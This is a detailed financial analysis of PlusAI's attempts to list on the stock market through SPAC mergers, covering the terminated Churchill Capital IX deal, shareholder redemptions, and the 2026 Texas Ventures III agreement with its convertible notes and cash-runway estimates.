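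PlusAI also identified material weaknesses in its financial controls for both 2024 and 2025. A material weakness is a gap in a company's checks that creates a reasonable possibility of a significant error in its accounts going unnoticed. It doesn't mean the accounts contain such an error. Private companies often report weaknesses when they prepare to list, typically because they have too few experienced accounting staff or haven't documented their procedures.

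Two years in a row is more worrying, especially for a company whose reported HyperFoundry revenue comes from one large contract. An accountant has to decide when PlusAI delivered the data, whether any services remained outstanding, and how to treat a customer that is also a development partner. A mistake on any of these could move much of the year's revenue into another period. FleetOwner's *PlusAI lands Traton funding, nears Nasdaq listing* reports that Churchill IX had wanted to see PlusAI's 2025 audit before holding its vote.

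### The case for selling only software

PlusAI could instead have built its own freight network and charged customers to move goods. It would have kept most of the savings from removing the driver, but would have had to pay for trucks, terminals and logistics staff. PlusAI argues that truck makers already have the factories, dealers and repair shops, and that fleets would rather buy from a company they know. Truck makers also have less reason to see a software supplier as a rival.

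The spending figures give this argument some support. PlusAI expects operating expenses to rise by only 10% between 2025 and 2027 while it prepares for a launch, and it doesn't need to finance its customers' trucks. It says it has spent more than $500 million on research since 2016, so starting again alone would be expensive for a truck maker.

In return, PlusAI gives up four-fifths of the fee and most of its control over the launch. The truck maker decides when the vehicle is ready, how hard its dealers sell it and perhaps what fleets pay. PlusAI acknowledges in its risk factors that its partners could delay or scale back their investment, and that it expects a few customers to provide much of its revenue. A single decision by TRATON could hurt both the SuperDrive launch and HyperFoundry sales.

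HyperFoundry also creates a risk, because the data, models and simulation tools that PlusAI sells through it to raise money are what a truck maker would need to develop more of the driving software itself. TRATON bought them for driver assistance, where the human stays responsible, which is still far from a Level 4 system. But the more PlusAI sells to its truck-making partners, the more easily they will be able to bargain over its 17 cents a mile.

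In a July note on Aurora, investment bank TD Cowen called self-driving trucks a sizable and compelling market, but cautioned that the industry was at an early stage and faced significant execution risks. If trucks sell slowly, PlusAI won't be left with idle vehicles, because it supplies software. But it will still have to pay for about $50 million of research a year, and it can't speed up sales by putting more trucks on the road itself.

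## January to April 2026: the postponed vote and the end of the Churchill deal

Churchill IX never held its vote on the merger. It postponed the meeting three times, by a total of 80 days, and each time gave public shareholders a later deadline for redeeming their shares. Churchill IX and PlusAI ended the agreement four days before the last of these dates.

### Four dates for one meeting

| Announced | Meeting | Redemption deadline | Reason given |
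| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 13 | February 3 | January 30 | – |
| January 27 | February 11 | February 9 | More time to talk to shareholders |
| February 9 | April 15 (provisional) | April 13 | Market conditions |
| March 31 | April 24 | April 22 | None |

The first postponement came one day after PlusAI announced its larger partnership with TRATON. Churchill Capital Corp IX told shareholders in a filing that its board wanted more time to engage with them, including about the TRATON news. That explanation is believable because the original redemption deadline was only four days after the announcement. But Churchill acknowledged in the same filing that the TRATON terms were non-binding, so shareholders had few firm terms to consider.

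Shareholders who had already asked to redeem their shares could withdraw their requests until the new deadline. "Engaging" with them may therefore have meant persuading some to keep their shares, which SPACs often try to do when a vote is close.

Churchill IX announced the second postponement on February 9, the day the redemption period was due to end at 5 p.m. The agent that collects redemption requests could probably have told the company by then roughly how much money was about to leave the trust. In its *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2026), Churchill IX attributes the delay to "current market conditions" and makes the April date depend on the market and on the completion of PlusAI's 2025 audit. The timing suggests that redemptions may have contributed to the delay, but it does not establish this, and Churchill IX never published the number of requests.

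Because of this delay, the merger also hadn't closed by February 17, after which either company could withdraw. Unless they extended that date, the deal then continued only because both still wanted it.

Only people who held shares on January 7 could still vote, and by April 24 that date would have been 107 days earlier. Someone who bought shares in March could redeem them but had no vote of their own, while someone who had sold later in January could still vote on the merger despite having no money in it. This is close to an extreme case of the separation of votes from economic interests that Rodrigues and Stegemoller criticise.

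PlusAI's *Churchill Capital Corp IX Announces Filing of Post-Effective Amendment* (2026) gives no reason for the last postponement, from April 15 to April 24, but the companies probably wanted to give shareholders enough time with the updated prospectus they had just filed. Shareholders normally get at least 20 days with such a document before they vote, and the SEC declared the update effective on April 2, only 13 days before the old meeting date. The new date was 22 days after the SEC's decision, the same interval the companies had allowed in January.

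### Why a cleared document needed updating

The SEC had cleared the S-4 as it stood on January 12, less than two weeks after 2025 ended, so it couldn't include PlusAI's audited results for that year. This hardly mattered for a vote on February 3, but by mid-April shareholders would have been relying on accounts that were presumably more than six months old while PlusAI had newer ones. Anyone who later lost money could have argued that the prospectus left out something important.

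A company can make small updates to an effective prospectus by filing a supplement. For a fundamental change, it files a post-effective amendment, a revised registration statement that the SEC has to declare effective again. The SEC declared the amendment effective in two days, compared with 115 days for the original. Its staff had studied most of the document over the winter and probably did little more review.

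The companies' announcement doesn't list the changes. Audited accounts for 2025 were almost certainly the main addition, since Churchill IX had tied the meeting date to the audit. Shareholders would then have been able to see a second year of material weaknesses in PlusAI's financial controls. The companies probably also added the $25 million TRATON contract, since it was by far the largest piece of business PlusAI had to show. PlusAI dates the contract to March 26, five days before the filing.

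The update removed one obstacle to a vote, the unfinished audit. If that had been the real reason for waiting since February, the companies could then have held the vote.

### Thirteen days in April

On an investor call on April 7, PlusAI's chief executive, David Liu, said that "now is the right time to enter the public markets", according to FleetOwner. PlusAI still expected to list in the second quarter, and the April 24 meeting fitted that plan.

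On April 20 the companies signed a termination agreement. The next day, Churchill Capital Corp IX disclosed that they had ended the merger by mutual consent "due to market conditions", and it cancelled both the meeting and the redemption deadline. Churchill IX mentioned no termination fee in the filing. SEC rules require a company to disclose any material penalty it incurs for ending a major agreement early, so Churchill IX probably owed PlusAI nothing. It didn't mention shared expenses either, so presumably each side paid its own.

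Some of Churchill IX's advisers were left without the fees they had hoped for. In its annual report, Churchill Capital Corp IX describes these arrangements:

- Citigroup was to receive $7 million for advice on the PlusAI merger, and possibly another $3 million, but only if the merger closed. It would then have given up its part of the $10.1 million that Churchill IX owed the banks from its original share sale.
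- Lawyers had done about $3.4 million of work by the end of 2025, payable only if Churchill IX completed a merger. In that case they would also receive a premium of 50% to 100%.
- A firm that investigated PlusAI for Churchill IX had already received $900,000 and was due another $150,000 at closing.

Churchill IX did have to pay its ordinary running costs, which rose from $0.8 million in 2024 to $3.9 million in 2025.

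Churchill IX said nothing in the filing about PlusAI's business. In its own announcement, PlusAI (2026) cited "significant commercial momentum", strong expected revenue and existing investors' support for its next capital raise. A spokesperson told Trucking Dive that PlusAI still planned to launch autonomous trucks in 2027, starting in Texas, and that the termination wouldn't affect its partnership with TRATON.

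A week later a PlusAI representative told Transport Topics that existing investors had "committed to participate" in the next funding round. FreightWaves lists Sequoia Capital China, FountainVest Partners, ClearVue Partners, Amazon and Mayfield among PlusAI's investors. PlusAI didn't say which investors had committed or how much they would invest, so it's unclear whether their money would replace what the company had hoped to raise from the listing.

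According to FleetOwner, Liu expected early in 2026 that the Churchill deal would raise several hundred million dollars, enough for PlusAI to reach commercialization without another funding round.

### Churchill IX returns the money

After the termination, Churchill IX had until August 6 to merge with another company. The terminated PlusAI agreement evidently still qualified Churchill IX for the three-month extension, unless it had signed a letter of intent with someone else.

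Churchill didn't complete another deal. On July 14, Churchill Capital Corp IX (2026) announced that it would wind up and pay public shareholders about $10.89 a share, or roughly $313 million in total. It set July 27 as the last trading day and expected to make the payments by July 28. The warrants expired worthless.

An investor who paid $10 for a unit in May 2024 and held it to the end earned about 3.9% a year, roughly what government securities would have paid. The sponsor lost the $7.3 million or so it had put in at the start. Any working-capital loan it had made since December was also at risk, because Churchill IX couldn't use trust money to repay it.

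Churchill IX could have asked its shareholders to extend its deadline to around May 2027, the end of the 36 months Nasdaq allows a SPAC. But it would have had to offer them redemption, and they had little reason to leave their money in for another year without a target. The sponsor apparently decided another attempt wasn't worth the cost.

### What the share price suggests

The companies didn't say what they meant by "market conditions." The phrase could refer to a general fall in share prices, a lack of interest in SPACs, or investors not wanting PlusAI shares at the agreed price. The companies also published no count of redemption requests and announced no PIPE.

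Equibles lists 29,475,000 Class A shares for Churchill IX both before and after the termination. The unchanged count does not show how many shareholders had asked to redeem their shares, because Churchill IX would have paid redemptions and cancelled those shares only when the merger closed.

The best public evidence is the price of Churchill IX's shares, compared with the money behind them.

| Date | Share price | Trust money per public share | Difference |
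| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 30, 2025 | $10.52 | about $10.47 | +5 cents |
| December 31, 2025 | $10.62 | about $10.70 | −8 cents |
| April 1, 2026 | $10.66 | about $10.78 | −12 cents |

The June price is calculated from the market value in Churchill IX's annual report. The other two prices come from MT Newswires' *Churchill Capital IX, PlusAI File Amended Registration Statement for Merger* (2025) and Google Finance's *Churchill Capital Corp IX*. The April trust figure is an estimate that assumes a steady rise from $10.70 at the end of December to the $10.89 paid in July.

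Three weeks after the companies signed the deal, investors were paying slightly more than the trust value, so they expected the merger to add a little value. Google Finance shows a high of $11.66 in the year to April 2026. The premium had gone by the end of December, and it did not return after the SEC's clearance on January 12 or the TRATON contract in March. Between December and April, the share price rose by 4 cents while the trust value rose by about 8 cents.

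In April, a shareholder would have received more by redeeming than by selling, and there was no sign of buyers who thought shares in the merged company would be worth more than the redemption cash. Under those conditions, funds that bought the shares for their redemption value nearly always redeem. Redemptions rarely reach 100% because individual investors sometimes miss the deadline or keep their shares out of loyalty.

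The 12-cent gap may also have persisted because professional investors doubted that the merger would close on time. Someone who bought at $10.66 on April 1 and redeemed after an April 24 vote would have made about 1.1% in a month or less, almost without risk. Professional investors look for such trades, and their buying usually closes the gap. But if the merger were delayed, their money would stay in the trust until the summer. A buyer who waited for the July payment made 2.2% in just under four months, or nearly 7% a year, a more ordinary return for a small, illiquid holding.

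I wouldn't put much weight on a few cents, because only about 14,000 shares traded on an average day. The lack of any premium is better evidence, because it had lasted since at least December.

### How much cash PlusAI could expect

The trust held about $310 million in April. For the merger to raise several hundred million dollars, either nearly all shareholders had to keep their shares or new investors had to replace those who redeemed. The merger agreement allowed for new investment, and the original $100 million cash condition had counted it along with what remained in the trust. The companies had good reason to seek a PIPE, but it isn't public whether they approached investors and failed or never seriously tried.

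Without one, redemptions at the 73% median from 2019 and 2020 would have left about $84 million. Citigroup, the lawyers and the investigators would have taken at least $12 million of that, leaving PlusAI with a disappointing but useful sum of roughly $70 million, about what it expected to spend in 2026.

At 90%, the trust would have supplied $31 million and PlusAI would have kept at most $19 million, enough for about three months. PlusAI would also have had to pay other costs of going public, such as its own legal and accounting bills. In return, the sponsor would have received shares with a nominal value of $79 million. This would have been a very expensive way to raise $19 million, and a private round from existing investors would have looked much better.

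So the decision to stop makes most sense if PlusAI expected redemptions well above the old median.

### The same sponsor's other deals

Michael Klein's group completed two other mergers in 2026, so a general collapse of the SPAC market is an unlikely explanation. The first was between Churchill Capital Corp X and Infleqtion, a quantum computing company. PrivSource's *PlusAI to Merge with Churchill Capital Corp IX (Churchill IX)* (2026) lists it as completed on February 16, one week after Churchill IX blamed market conditions for its second postponement.

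PlusAI and Infleqtion had the same backer and faced the same stock market, but only Infleqtion completed its merger. Its listing in February showed that the market was open to a company investors wanted to own. Infleqtion had a PIPE of more than $125 million, agreed when it announced the merger in 2025, and worked in a field that investors were enthusiastic about.

The second merger, between Churchill XI and Agility Robotics, shows how a company can survive heavy redemptions, which in this case took about $262 million out of the trust. According to secwatch.observer's *Churchill XI holders approve Agility Robotics merger* (2026), Agility still expected about $465 million in gross capital:

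- $164 million from the trust
- $201 million from a PIPE at $10 a share, led by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn
- $100 million that investors had already paid in

secwatch.observer's *Agility Robotics closes SPAC merger at $2.5B equity value* (2026) reports that Agility raised its last $100 million in July through agreements that promised investors shares later. The money was expensive, as the investors received about 13 million shares, or one for every $7.72 they put in. Still, nearly two-thirds of Agility's money came from investors who couldn't redeem, while PlusAI had announced no such funding.

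The Agility merger also seems to have avoided a flaw in PlusAI's terms. It valued new shares for Agility's owners at $10.287364 each, the same price that redeeming shareholders received. PlusAI's agreement with Churchill IX used a fixed price of $10, even though the redemption price had risen to $10.70 by the end of 2025.

Churchill XI completed its deal more than six months after the PlusAI merger ended, so conditions may have improved by then. The Infleqtion merger is the better test because it took place at the same time.

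### Aurora, Kodiak and Einride

PlusAI might instead have suffered from a problem common to self-driving truck companies. FleetOwner took the termination as a sign that funding for autonomous vehicles was still volatile. Three competitors had chosen the same route to the stock market.

Aurora merged with Reinvent Technology Partners Y in November 2021, when investors were much keener on SPACs. It raised about $1.8 billion, more than half of it from a PIPE at $10 a share. By July 2023 it was selling new shares for $3 or less. Early investors had lost most of their money on paper, but the company was still able to raise another $820 million.

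Aurora used the money to get further than PlusAI. In spring 2025 it began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck maker Paccar, though the software kept driving. PlusAI's launch also depends on when truck makers feel comfortable.

Kodiak, the closer comparison, merged with Ares Acquisition Corporation II at a pre-money value of about $2.5 billion in September 2025, three months after PlusAI signed with Churchill IX. Holders of nearly nine-tenths of the public shares took their money out, so only $63 million came from a trust that had held more than $500 million. The merger still raised about $275 million because other investors had committed more than $200 million.

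This makes the 90% redemption scenario for PlusAI look realistic. Churchill IX's shareholders and board would have known about Kodiak's redemptions before the planned vote, and PlusAI had no outside investors to replace the redeemed money.

Kodiak could also show investors driverless trucks doing paid work, whereas PlusAI's driverless runs had taken place on a test track. Its customer Atlas Energy Solutions had been running Kodiak's trucks without a driver in the West Texas oilfields since around the start of 2025. These trucks used private industrial roads, which are an easier setting than a highway, and Kodiak still used safety drivers on its California freight runs in 2026.

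The Swedish company Einride agreed in November 2025 to merge with Legato Merger Corp. III at a pre-money value of $1.8 billion, and sought up to $100 million from a PIPE. It operates driverless electric trucks that have no cab and are supervised remotely, mostly on short, fixed routes. This is a narrower problem than driving 600 miles along Interstate 35. The agreement is evidence that another SPAC was willing to back an autonomous truck company that winter, and that the parties wanted outside money from the beginning.

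Falling prices for Aurora or Kodiak shares may have made PlusAI's fixed $1.2 billion valuation harder to sell to investors. Those who wanted exposure to driverless trucks could already buy shares in either company, so PlusAI had to look like better value. But PlusAI and Churchill IX never gave this as a reason. Churchill IX's shares had also lost their premium by December, so a later fall in the sector could only have worsened an existing problem.

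### Who had reason to leave?

A lack of votes is an unlikely explanation, because the sponsor held a large block of shares. Even the move to Delaware needed only two-thirds of the votes cast, so shareholders who didn't vote couldn't have blocked it.

The sponsor's agreement provided for postponing a meeting if there were too few votes or too little cash to meet the $100 million condition. The companies had removed that condition in September, but its inclusion shows that they considered a cash shortage a serious possibility when they signed the deal.

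The sponsor had the least to gain from ending the deal. It could have profited on its investment with PlusAI's shares at little more than $1, however many public shareholders redeemed. Agreeing to end the deal exposed it to the loss it took in July. It may have worried that a badly funded listing would hurt the reputation of Klein's later SPACs, or that so few public shares would remain that Nasdaq would refuse the listing.

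PlusAI had more reason to end the deal. It would have taken on the costs of being a listed company and given the sponsor a large block of shares, perhaps in return for only enough cash to cover a few months' spending. Its existing investors said they would fund another round. The agreement's February 17 date probably also gave PlusAI the right to leave without the sponsor's consent, which would have made a mutual termination easy to negotiate.

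The main objection to this account is that PlusAI agreed in September 2025 to give up its minimum cash condition, so it must have been willing then to list with less than $100 million. Perhaps it expected to find a PIPE or thought redemptions would be moderate, and changed its mind when neither happened. Liu's optimism on April 7 is a weak objection, since a chief executive still trying to persuade shareholders to stay could hardly sound doubtful.

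Expected redemptions, with no PIPE to replace the money, are therefore the most likely immediate cause. Doubts about PlusAI itself probably explain why investors didn't want to stay at that price. Its main product had no paying driverless customers, its launch date depended on truck makers, and nearly all its projected growth came after 2027. Those doubts overlap with caution about self-driving trucks in general, but Kodiak had raised more than $200 million from outside investors at twice PlusAI's valuation only months before. The number of redemption requests on February 9 would do much to settle the question, but Churchill IX has never released it.

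## September to December 2026: a third merger agreement and large redemptions

PlusAI's third merger agreement included outside money that redemptions by public shareholders couldn't reduce, which the Churchill deal never had. When PlusAI announced the agreement on September 3, 2026, Texas Ventures III held about $236 million in trust, and other investors had committed a little over $60 million. Trucking Dive added the two and reported that PlusAI could receive $300 million. As with Churchill IX, that total assumed no redemptions. By October 19, holders of nearly four-fifths of the public shares had redeemed them for cash.

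The parties probably signed a week before the announcement. MarketBeat's *Texas Ventures Acquisition III (TVACU) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026) shows that the SPAC filed its report on the evening of September 2, and Equibles gives August 27 as the date of the event. September 2 was the fourth business day after August 27, which is the deadline for disclosing a major agreement.

### A lower price and a much larger earnout

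The agreement gives PlusAI a pre-money equity value of $800 million, or 80 million shares at $10 each. That is a third less than Churchill IX had agreed to pay.

In its September presentation, PlusAI describes the lower valuation as a discount to its listed competitors. It values the merged company at about $1.0 billion and lists three competitors at $13.4 billion, $1.3 billion and $0.8 billion in August, so one was already valued below PlusAI. Those competitors had reached highs of $17.9 billion, $3.7 billion and $1.4 billion earlier in the year, so falling prices in the sector may explain part of the cut. PlusAI was also in a weak bargaining position after two failed deals.

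The headline price is a third lower, but the earnout is much larger. PlusAI's owners could receive up to 63 million additional shares after the merger, compared with 15 million under the agreement with Churchill IX. With the full earnout, they would get 143 million shares in total, 8 million more than the maximum under the Churchill agreement.

Earnouts usually depend on the share price reaching set targets, so other shareholders would normally be diluted only after their shares had risen. But the merged company would start with roughly 98 million shares, so issuing another 63 million would cut their stakes by almost 40%.

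### Yorkville as sponsor and lender

Yorkville Advisors, the investment firm behind Texas Ventures III, makes much of its money by financing listed companies through convertible debt and share purchases. It did not set up the SPAC. According to SPAC Research's *Texas Ventures Acquisition III Corp*, the SPAC raised $225 million in April 2025 and had 18 months to complete a merger.

Yorkville took over the SPAC that September. Its affiliate bought 7.5 million founder shares and 4.7 million private warrants from the original sponsor for $7.4 million, and all the directors and officers agreed to resign, according to Reuters' *Texas Ventures Acquisition III Corp. Announces Transfer of Control* (2025). That works out to about 99 cents per founder share, ignoring the warrants. The shares are nominally worth $75 million at the agreed $10 each, but will be worthless if the SPAC winds up without a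 merger.

SiliconANGLE reports that funds managed by Yorkville are also among the investors who committed the $60 million. The others include existing PlusAI investors and new institutions. PlusAI's presentation doesn't show how much each group is providing.

The split matters because Yorkville's money is weaker evidence of PlusAI's value than a new institution's. A new institution that lends $20 million has to expect a good return on the loan, whereas Yorkville could accept a poor one because the loan helps to close a merger that makes its founder shares valuable.

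The terms also make this a weaker endorsement than an ordinary PIPE. Only about $4 million of the total is common stock at $10 a share, and those investors receive warrants too. Nearly all the rest is debt, bought at a discount.

### What the convertible notes pay

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. The investors will pay $57.5 million for notes with a principal of $63.9 million, so PlusAI will owe about $1.11 for every dollar it receives. The notes run for five years and carry annual interest of 8% if paid in cash, or 10% if added to the debt. They come with warrants to buy shares at $12.

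The notes are senior and guaranteed but unsecured, so their holders rank ahead of shareholders and any junior lenders but have no claim on particular assets, such as PlusAI's software or driving data.

At the initial conversion price of $12, the full principal converts into 5.325 million shares. The table compares the value of those shares at three share prices with the repayment holders could wait for instead. The last column shows what the same $57.5 million would be worth if spent on ordinary shares at $10. The table leaves out interest and warrants.

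| Share price | Notes converted at $12 | Principal due if not converted | Ordinary shares bought at $10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $6 | $32.0 million | $63.9 million | $34.5 million |
| $12 | $63.9 million | $63.9 million | $69.0 million |
| $18 | $95.9 million | $63.9 million | $103.5 million |

At a share price of $6, the ordinary shareholder has lost 40%. The noteholders are still owed $63.9 million, more than they paid, but they get it only if PlusAI can repay it. At $12, converting the notes into shares is worth the same as repayment. At $18, the noteholders convert and make a profit of about two-thirds of what they paid.

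The ordinary shares appear to do slightly better at the two higher prices, but the notes pay about $5.1 million a year in cash interest. At $18 a share, eighteen months of interest makes up the difference. The warrants would then put the noteholders ahead, since each is worth at least $6 at that price.

If they never convert and PlusAI repays on time, the holders earn about 10.7% a year with cash interest, or 12.3% if the interest is added to the debt. Adding it would save PlusAI cash early on, but assuming annual compounding, the debt would grow to roughly $103 million after five years, a large sum for a company that has yet to start selling its main product.

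The word "initial" in the terms implies that the conversion price can change. Some convertible notes reset the price when the shares fall. If these notes reset to $6, the holders could take 10.65 million shares instead of 5.325 million, doubling the dilution for other shareholders. Without a reset, PlusAI would have to repay the notes. Raising the $63.9 million by selling shares at $6 would dilute other shareholders by about the same amount, but PlusAI would have until the notes fell due to find the money.

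### The October vote

Texas Ventures III filed its Form S-4 on October 9, five weeks after announcing the merger. Churchill IX had taken 15 weeks from signing. PlusAI could presumably reuse much of the earlier document, including the description of its business and its audited accounts for 2025.

That was still far too late for the SPAC's deadline of October 24. Its managers had warned in August of substantial doubt that it could continue, because it was short of cash and had less than a year before it would have to wind up. It therefore asked its shareholders to let it extend the deadline, month by month, to July 24, 2027, and they agreed on October 19.

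Such a vote also lets public shareholders redeem their shares. Holders of 17,699,488 of the 22.5 million public shares redeemed them for about $10.63 each, withdrawing $188.2 million. Churchill IX had avoided such redemptions while its deal was pending because its rules gave it three more months without a vote.

The redemption rate was 78.7%, whereas PlusAI had assumed in September that redemptions would total 57.6% through closing. PlusAI seems to have calculated that assumption from a round number rather than forecast it. Its table shows exactly $100 million coming from the $236 million trust, which is the amount left after redemptions of 57.6%.

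A higher redemption rate would not have been surprising. PlusAI's 57.6% was below the 73% median that Klausner and colleagues found for 2019 and 2020, and Kodiak had lost nearly nine-tenths of its trust a year earlier. The SPAC's shareholder list also suggested a higher rate. Eight investment firms, including AQR, Barclays, Karpus and Hudson Bay, had filed the ownership reports that investors normally make when they hold more than 5%. Several of them regularly buy SPAC shares to collect the trust value. Some of the reports were updates and may have disclosed a sale, but the shareholders still look more like short-term lenders than future PlusAI investors.

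The redemptions are only weak evidence about PlusAI, since most funds of this kind would have redeemed their shares regardless of which company the SPAC planned to buy.

### Why some shareholders may have stayed

The redemptions left 4,800,512 public shares outstanding and about $51 million in the trust. That money is not committed to PlusAI, because the remaining holders can still redeem when the merger comes to a vote, and they now have a better reason to wait until then.

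The sponsor agreed to lend Texas Ventures III $145,000 to put into the trust for each month of extension, an amount it set before the vote. Each payment is worth 3 cents a share across the 4.8 million shares left after the redemptions, compared with less than a cent across the 22.5 million before them. Nine payments would add $1,305,000, or 27 cents a share.

The trust also earns interest. edgar.tools' *Texas Ventures Acquisition III Corp Fair Value Disclosure* lists its value at the end of 2025 as $232.5 million, or $10.33 a share. The rise to $10.63 by October is equivalent to about 3.6% a year. With the monthly payments, a holder who stays should earn roughly 7% a year with very little risk, and can then redeem before the merger closes. Some of the 4.8 million shares surely belong to people who want to own PlusAI, but a fund with no interest in the company could reasonably have kept its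 shares too.

So far, investors haven't paid extra for a stake in PlusAI through the third deal. The shares closed at $10.66 on October 27, about the same as their redemption value after the first monthly payment. Churchill IX's shares had also traded without a premium in its last months.

### How much money is left

In September, PlusAI expected to receive $135 million after the merger: $100 million from the trust and $60 million from the committed investors, less $25 million in transaction costs. With $51 million from the trust instead of $100 million, the total falls to about $86 million.

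PlusAI called the $135 million "net cash", which is accurate only if the notes are treated as already converted into shares. Holders would not convert at $12 while the shares traded at $10, so the notes are debt until the price rises. The table therefore also shows the cash minus the notes' $63.9 million principal.

The ownership columns follow PlusAI's method. They count the notes as converted at $12 and exclude warrants, unvested awards and the earnout.

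| Redemptions | Cash after costs | Cash minus notes | PlusAI's owners | Public shareholders | PIPE investors | Sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September assumption | $135 million | $71 million | 77.6% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| After October 19 | $86 million | $22 million | 81.7% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| Half of the remaining shares also redeemed | $61 million | −$3 million | 83.8% | 2.5% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
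| All of the remaining shares also redeemed | $35 million | −$29 million | 85.9% | 0% | 6.0% | 8.1% |

PlusAI rounded the committed money down to $60 million. The reported amounts add up to $61.5 million, so each cash figure could be about $1.5 million higher. The presentation also leaves out PlusAI's existing cash and debt, which could make a larger difference than the rounding.

The second row is the best result still possible without new investors. The third and fourth rows are more realistic, since the remaining shareholders get another chance to redeem their shares, and most SPAC shareholders do. In the last row, PlusAI would borrow $63.9 million, give the sponsor shares with a nominal value of $75 million, and end up with $35 million in cash.

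The merger would give PlusAI a listing as well as cash, and a listed company can sell more shares later, as Aurora did in 2023. For the cash alone, the merger looks like a bad trade. PlusAI probably sees it as a route to later fundraising, in which case the share price after the merger matters more to it than the amount left in the trust.

### Who pays for the founder shares?

The redemptions raised the sponsor's stake in the SPAC from 25% to 61%, because only 4.8 million public shares remain alongside the 7.5 million founder shares. Counting the founder shares, the trust holds about $4.15 per SPAC share.

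If PlusAI is worth the agreed $800 million and nobody else redeems, the merged company would be worth about $822 million after adding $86 million in cash and subtracting the notes. With the notes treated as debt, it would have 92.7 million shares, worth $8.87 each.

A public shareholder who gave up $10.63 to hold one of those shares has lost about 17%. PlusAI's owners lose about 11%, measured against the agreement's value of $10 a share. But they hold 80 million shares, so their total loss is about $91 million, compared with about $8 million for the remaining public shareholders combined.

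Most of that value goes to the sponsor, whose shares would be worth about $67 million. Transaction costs account for another $25 million, and the discount on the notes makes up most of the rest.

For a public shareholder who kept their shares to do as well as one who redeemed in October, PlusAI would have to be worth about $963 million without the new money, 20% more than the agreed price. The equivalent gap in the Churchill deal was about 15%, so the case for keeping the shares is now slightly weaker, even though the price fell by a third. A lower valuation helps public shareholders only if PlusAI's true value has not fallen by as much.

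Warrants add to the dilution if the shares rise above $11.50. Each unit that Texas Ventures III sold in 2025 contained half a warrant, and a whole warrant buys one share at that price. There are 11.25 million public warrants, more than twice the number of public shares left, because investors who redeemed their shares in October could keep their warrants. At $18 a share the public warrants would be worth at least $73 million, and the sponsor has another 4.7 million private warrants. PlusAI would receive cash if holders paid to exercise their warrants, but it would be selling shares well below the market price.

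### Why the deal can still close

The agreement requires at least $40 million in cash at closing. PlusAI said in September that the committed financing alone was enough to meet this, according to SiliconANGLE. PlusAI and Texas Ventures III can therefore complete the merger even if every remaining public shareholder redeems.

After $25 million in transaction costs, the $61.5 million would fall to $36.5 million, which is below the threshold. PlusAI's statement can therefore be correct only if the condition counts the money before at least some of those costs are deducted. It also depends on the investors paying. They have signed commitments, but such commitments have their own conditions.

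Still, this deal improves on the Churchill deal because it has a cash minimum and PlusAI has a way to reach it. By the end, the Churchill deal had no meaningful cash minimum and no announced outside money.

The sponsor should win the vote easily, because its founder shares alone carry 61% of the votes in Texas Ventures III, enough for any decision that needs a simple majority. If the merger includes a move from the Cayman Islands to an American state, the move would probably need two-thirds of the votes cast. Even if every shareholder voted, the sponsor would need support from only about 15% of the public shares to reach that threshold.

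PortfolioSavvy lists a filing in which the sponsor reported a 28% stake in February, three percentage points more than the founder shares would give it, which suggests that Yorkville owned roughly 900,000 other shares. If Yorkville kept them through October and is free to vote them, it could approve the whole merger without any outside support, and the vote would not show what public shareholders think of PlusAI.

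Nasdaq's minimum numbers of shareholders and freely tradable shares are a more serious obstacle. Shares that their owners have agreed not to sell usually don't count. The 4.8 million public shares are probably enough for a listing. If nearly all of them are redeemed, the parties may have to let some of PlusAI's existing shareholders sell early. A sponsor can also offer some of its own shares to investors who promise not to redeem, and Yorkville has plenty.

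### How long the cash would last

PlusAI expects operating expenses of $77 million in 2027. Cash interest on the notes would bring its spending to about $82 million. The table shows how long the new money would last at that rate, first with no revenue and then with $50 million from HyperFoundry, the bottom of PlusAI's target range for the year.

| Cash after the merger | No revenue | $50 million of revenue a year |
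| --- | --- | --- |
| $86 million | about 13 months | about 2 years and 8 months |
| $61 million | about 9 months | about 1 year and 11 months |
| $35 million | about 5 months | about 13 months |

Readers can use the table to check the claim by Texas Ventures III's chief executive, Troy Rillo, that the merger and PlusAI's operations should fund the company through 2027. Neither column is a forecast, however, and both leave out PlusAI's existing cash and debt, the costs of being listed and the direct costs of HyperFoundry.

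If PlusAI starts the year with $86 million, the claim holds even without a new customer. If it starts with $35 million, it would need about $47 million of revenue in 2027 for the claim to hold, which is slightly less than the bottom of its target range but nearly twice the TRATON contract. The claim is therefore plausible, but after heavy redemptions it would depend mostly on a data business with one known customer.

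PlusAI would have little money to spare in any of these cases if the driverless launch slipped into 2028. It would then probably have to raise more soon after listing, and the existing notes would rank ahead of any new shares. Yorkville would be an obvious source. According to PlusAI's presentation, Yorkville has made more than 825 investments over 25 years, and the largest of the four recent financings listed was for "up to $5B". Those amounts are maximums, and companies that use such arrangements often receive much less. PlusAI could sell shares to Yorkville in stages at the market price without having to find new investors each time, but if the price fell, each stage would be more dilutive than the last.

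### Where the listing stood in December

PlusAI was almost certainly still a private company in early December 2026. The latest filings on Equibles's list, from October 21, include neither an amended S-4 nor a date for the merger vote, and the SEC had not declared the S-4 effective by then. A merger could hardly have closed in the next six weeks, because the SEC's review and the notice period before a vote normally take longer.

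The sponsor paid for the first month's extension on October 21, which moved the SPAC's deadline to November 24. It very probably made the next payment needed to extend the deadline again, because missing a payment of $145,000 would have put at risk the $7.4 million it had spent on founder shares and warrants. Yorkville had also lent the SPAC $250,000 interest-free on September 30 for running costs, and can convert the loan into units at $10 each.

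PlusAI told investors in September that it would list in the second half of 2026. To hold a vote by December 31 with the usual notice, it would have needed SEC clearance by about December 11, nine weeks after filing. The SEC's review of the Churchill filing took more than 16 weeks, about six of them during the government shutdown. A review of the same length would end on February 1, 2027, or around December 20 without the shutdown weeks. Allowing for the notice period, a vote between mid-January and late February seems a reasonable guess.

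The review could go faster because the SEC's staff already know PlusAI's business. But the notes and Yorkville's two roles are new, and staff may well ask how the SPAC's board handled the conflict of interest. The accounts will also need updating during the review. If it runs much past mid-February, the companies may have to wait for PlusAI's audited 2026 results, as Churchill IX waited for the 2025 audit.

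Texas Ventures III has more time than Churchill IX had at the same stage. It can continue until July 24, 2027, as long as its sponsor keeps making the monthly payments. If the merger hasn't closed by then, the SPAC would need another shareholder vote to continue, and holders of the remaining public shares could redeem again.
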